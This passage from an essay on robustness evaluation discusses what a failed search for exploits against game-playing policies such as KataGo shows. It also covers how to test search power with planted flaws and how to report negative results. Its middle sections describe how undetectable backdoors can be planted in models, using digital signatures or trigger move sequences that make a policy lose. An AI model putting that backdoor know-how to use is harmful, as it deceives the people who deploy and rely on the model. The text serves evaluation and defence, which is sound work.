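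The exploiter beat an early version of the policy, so the code can work, but that doesn't show that the search was strong enough to beat later versions. Researchers should report a run without any wins as a failed experiment rather than a negative result.

### Exploits that training is unlikely to find

Suppose the target loses only if its opponent plays one exact sequence of 12 moves, with 10 options for each move. An exploiter that plays at random finds this sequence once in $10^{12}$ games on average. At 1,000 games a second, $10^{12}$ games take about 32 years. A search of a million games has a one-in-a-million chance of success, even though the exploit wins every time.

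The search is much easier if each correct move visibly improves the exploiter's position, because the exploiter can then learn the moves one at a time. It would need about 10 attempts for each move, or 120 in total. Without this feedback, finding the exploit takes about eight billion times as many attempts, even though the exploit is equally damaging in both cases.

Most real weaknesses probably lie between these extremes, but a researcher who has found nothing can't tell which kind the target has. If an exploit gives no reward until the last move, the learning curve is as flat as it would be with no exploit.

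A curriculum can reduce the problem, and so can a search that uses the target's estimates to find positions it misjudges. Both depend on some sign of the weakness appearing before the full sequence is complete.

### What the work on planted backdoors proves

The person who trains a policy can also hide an exploit in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this kind of exploit, called a backdoor, can be undetectable in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

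Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. Someone who can only run the classifier would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

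Someone who can read the classifier's weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second kind of backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the full model and its training data. They prove this only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves, and random networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also notes that the results apply to specific training algorithms, not to all deep learning models.

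These proofs concern classifiers, not game-playing policies. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which uses a similar idea to mark AI agents so their owners can identify them, explains that constructions for classifiers can't be reused directly for agents that reason and act over many steps.

Still, the signature construction seems likely to carry over to a board game, because a deterministic policy maps the history of a game to a move much as a classifier maps an input to a category. The policy could check whether the opponent's moves encode a valid signature, and resign if they do. With 10 options per move, a 256-bit signature would take about 77 moves, and the opponent would have to avoid losing before then. This argument is informal. The backdoor would also be hard to keep private once used, because anyone who saw the game could beat a deterministic target by replaying the moves.

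Researchers have planted simpler backdoors in game-playing policies through training. *BACKDOORL* (2021) trains a policy to lose as fast as possible, then combines it with one that tries to win. The finished agent plays normally until its opponent performs a trigger sequence, and then starts to lose. The paper demonstrates the backdoor experimentally but doesn't prove that it is undetectable.

Exploiters are well suited to finding such triggers. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains a separate policy with the target's reward reversed, which is essentially how researchers train an exploiter in a zero-sum game. According to the paper, the search is much larger because the trigger is a sequence of unknown length. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for trigger sequences with Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible continuations.

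A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a deliberate backdoor, particularly one that uses cryptography. If an untrusted party trained the target, Goldwasser and colleagues advise users to assume the risk remains. One remedy they discuss is to verify the training process, including the random numbers it used.

### Testing the search with planted flaws

Researchers can estimate detection power by testing whether the search finds a flaw they know exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. They typically support a new defence by attacking it and reporting how often the attack fails, just as researchers studying games treat a failed search for an exploiter as evidence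 that a policy is hard to exploit.

For each test image, Zimmermann and colleagues made a copy of the defended classifier that was certain to have a flaw. They replaced the network's final layer and left the rest unchanged. They trained the new layer to distinguish slightly altered versions of the image from versions altered by the most that the attacker was allowed, and used the copy only if it separated the two groups perfectly. Each image in the second group was then a successful attack, so an attack method that found none had missed attacks that existed.

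Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find the planted flaw for at least 95% of images. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One attack found the flaw for only 4% of images, because a programming error let the network's behaviour change during the attack. After they corrected the error and increased the attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted flaw. Against the real defence, it reduced the classifier's accuracy from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

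Another defence included a detector for suspicious images, which the original attack had ignored. An attack designed to get past the detector as well found 99% of the planted flaws and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is sound, since two faulty evaluations passed. In one, the attack method worked, but the evaluators had aimed it at the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one. In the other, the planted flaws were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

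A test can also be too hard. For four defences, newer attacks broke the real defence but still found fewer than 95% of the planted flaws. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every flaw. The attack passes if random guessing does much worse on that version.

### Estimating detection power in games

The same approach should work for game-playing policies. Researchers could use the method in *BACKDOORL* to plant a flaw in each of 20 copies of the target. The flaws should differ in how many exact moves it takes to exploit them and how much the target loses when they are exploited. A second team that doesn't know the flaws would then run the search against each copy.

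Even if the search finds all 20 flaws, considerable uncertainty remains. That result shows, with 95% confidence, that the search has at least an 86% chance of detecting a flaw of this kind. If the probability of a serious exploit was 80% before a search with 86% power, a failed search lowers it to about 36%. Showing with the same confidence that the power is at least 95% would take 59 successes out of 59.

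Running the full search 20 more times may take too much compute. Researchers can instead run a shorter version, such as one that stops after a tenth of the budget. The full search includes the shorter one, so it would find at least as many of the planted flaws, and the estimate will tend to be too low rather than too high.

A second test is to run the search from scratch against an older program with a known weakness and see whether it rediscovers the exploit. Researchers must not choose settings already known to reveal the weakness. KataGo would be a good choice because it had two very different weaknesses. A search that finds the passing trick but not the ring strategy may be too short to find any but the easiest exploits.

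Running the search on earlier checkpoints of the target also shows how the compute needed to find an exploit grows as the target gets stronger. Suppose the search needs 2 GPU-days to exploit the first checkpoint, 6 for the second and 18 for the third. The next might well need about 54, so a failed search of 20 GPU-days would be very weak evidence that it has no exploit. The same failure would be stronger evidence if every earlier checkpoint had needed only about 2 GPU-days.

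Trivial policies are less useful for this purpose because a search that does well against them can still miss most of a strong target's weaknesses.

### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

Researchers plant only the kinds of flaws they think of. A team that thinks of exploits as unusual sequences of moves will plant such sequences, and may also design its search to look for them. It might not plant anything like KataGo's difficulty with rings, which depends on a group's shape and can arise through many different sequences.

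Known exploits are a biased sample because they are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has found yet. A search that rediscovers nine out of ten known exploits may therefore find a much smaller share of the unknown ones.

Self-play training also removes some natural flaws before the evaluation begins. The program repeatedly plays against an opponent much like an exploiter, and it tends to correct only the weaknesses that this opponent finds. An exploiter with a similar network and search may then miss the ones that remain. Researchers add planted flaws after training, so those flaws haven't been filtered in this way.

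Some natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones. A planted flaw might have a single exact trigger, whereas the ring strategy works with many arrangements of stones, and an exploiter needs to find only one. The measured detection power could therefore be too low or too high, but the selection effects are a good reason to treat it as optimistic. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing their own test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good evaluation.

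### What a failure does show

A failed search is better evidence of what similar attackers can achieve than of how exploitable the target is. If 20 independent searches with the same method and budget all fail, we can be 95% confident that another such search has less than a 14% chance of succeeding. This bound holds however many exploits the target has, because it covers only the success rate of this kind of search, not the exploits it might miss.

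Tseng and colleagues use a related measure, the compute needed to train an exploiter that can beat the target. Repeated failures at a given compute budget are good evidence that an attacker using the same method would usually need more. The measure can also be compared with the compute used to train the target. One of their exploiters beat a defended version of KataGo with less than 5% of the compute used to train that version.

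Real attackers often have less information than evaluators. LBR uses the target's action probabilities for every hand it could hold, which no opponent at a poker table can see. Evaluators can also lose a million practice games and use up only computing time, while an attacker might lose money in each game or have an account closed. If a search fails with these advantages, an attacker who runs the same search without them is unlikely to do better.

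But an attacker may not run the same search. A human expert might recognise a pattern that no exploiter has tried, or somebody might obtain the target's weights when the evaluators could see only its moves. A computing budget that seemed large during the evaluation may seem small a few years later, when computing is cheaper.

For some purposes, evidence about attackers similar to those tested is enough. The developer of a poker program for casual players may only need to know that ordinary opponents won't find a profitable exploit. If a single successful attack could do serious harm, a developer needs stronger evidence, such as the upper bounds on exploitability that exist for some small games.

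### What changes after deployment

A negative result applies only to the version tested. An update can introduce a weakness or change the target's play enough to expose an old one, so researchers should repeat at least a short search after each update. Checking only that the old exploiters lose isn't enough, because new ones may still win, as happened with the defended versions of KataGo.

A deployed program may also play far more games than the evaluators did. Suppose ordinary opponents find a winning line by chance once in a million games. A test of 100,000 games would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If the deployed program played 10 million games a day, opponents would find it about 10 times a day.

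The number of attackers has a similar effect. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A search that represents one attacker well can therefore greatly understate the risk from all of them.

Once one person finds an exploit, others can copy it. After the ring strategy became public, online Go players found new variations of it, and KataGo's developer added these to the program's training. How hard an exploit is to find may therefore matter much less than how hard it is to use, and people could use this one to win without a computer's help.

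The game or the program may differ in use from what the evaluators tested. Opponents in a real poker game can make bets that the evaluators didn't make available to the exploiter, and a Go server may score games by different rules. The program may also search less when the server is busy, or retain data from earlier games that the evaluators cleared during testing.

Tseng and colleagues note that large language models also fail badly when given adversarial inputs. As with KataGo, a defended language model's resistance to earlier attacks is weak evidence that it will resist attacks people design with its defence in mind.

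### How to state a negative result

"We found no exploit" is too vague to be useful. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, includes stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, adapting attacks to the defence, and running basic checks, such as whether allowing the attack to make larger changes increases its success rate. A report of a negative result for a game-playing policy should include the same information, along with an estimate of how likely the search was to find an exploit if one existed.

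For an imaginary Go program, a good statement might read:

> The evaluators looked for exploiters that would win at least half their games against version 3 of the program. The program searched 800 positions per move, kept no memory between games, and played under the scoring rules of the server where it will play. The exploiters could query its network but not read its weights. The evaluators trained 15 exploiters by three methods, using 100 GPU-days in total. None reached the target. The best won 12 of 1,000 new games (1.2%), and its results had stopped improving. To estimate how often their search would find a flaw, the evaluators planted a different one in each of 20 copies of the program. A search with a tenth of the full budget found 17 of them (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%), but none of five additional flaws that required more than eight exact moves. If natural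 flaws are as easy to find as the first 20, a reader who previously thought a serious exploit was 80% likely should now think it is about 38% likely, or 60% using the low end of the confidence interval. An attacker with similar methods, access and computing power would probably fail. The result does not give an upper bound on the program's exploitability or rule out deliberate backdoors or exploits that require long exact sequences. It also does not apply to later versions, other rules or attackers with much larger budgets.
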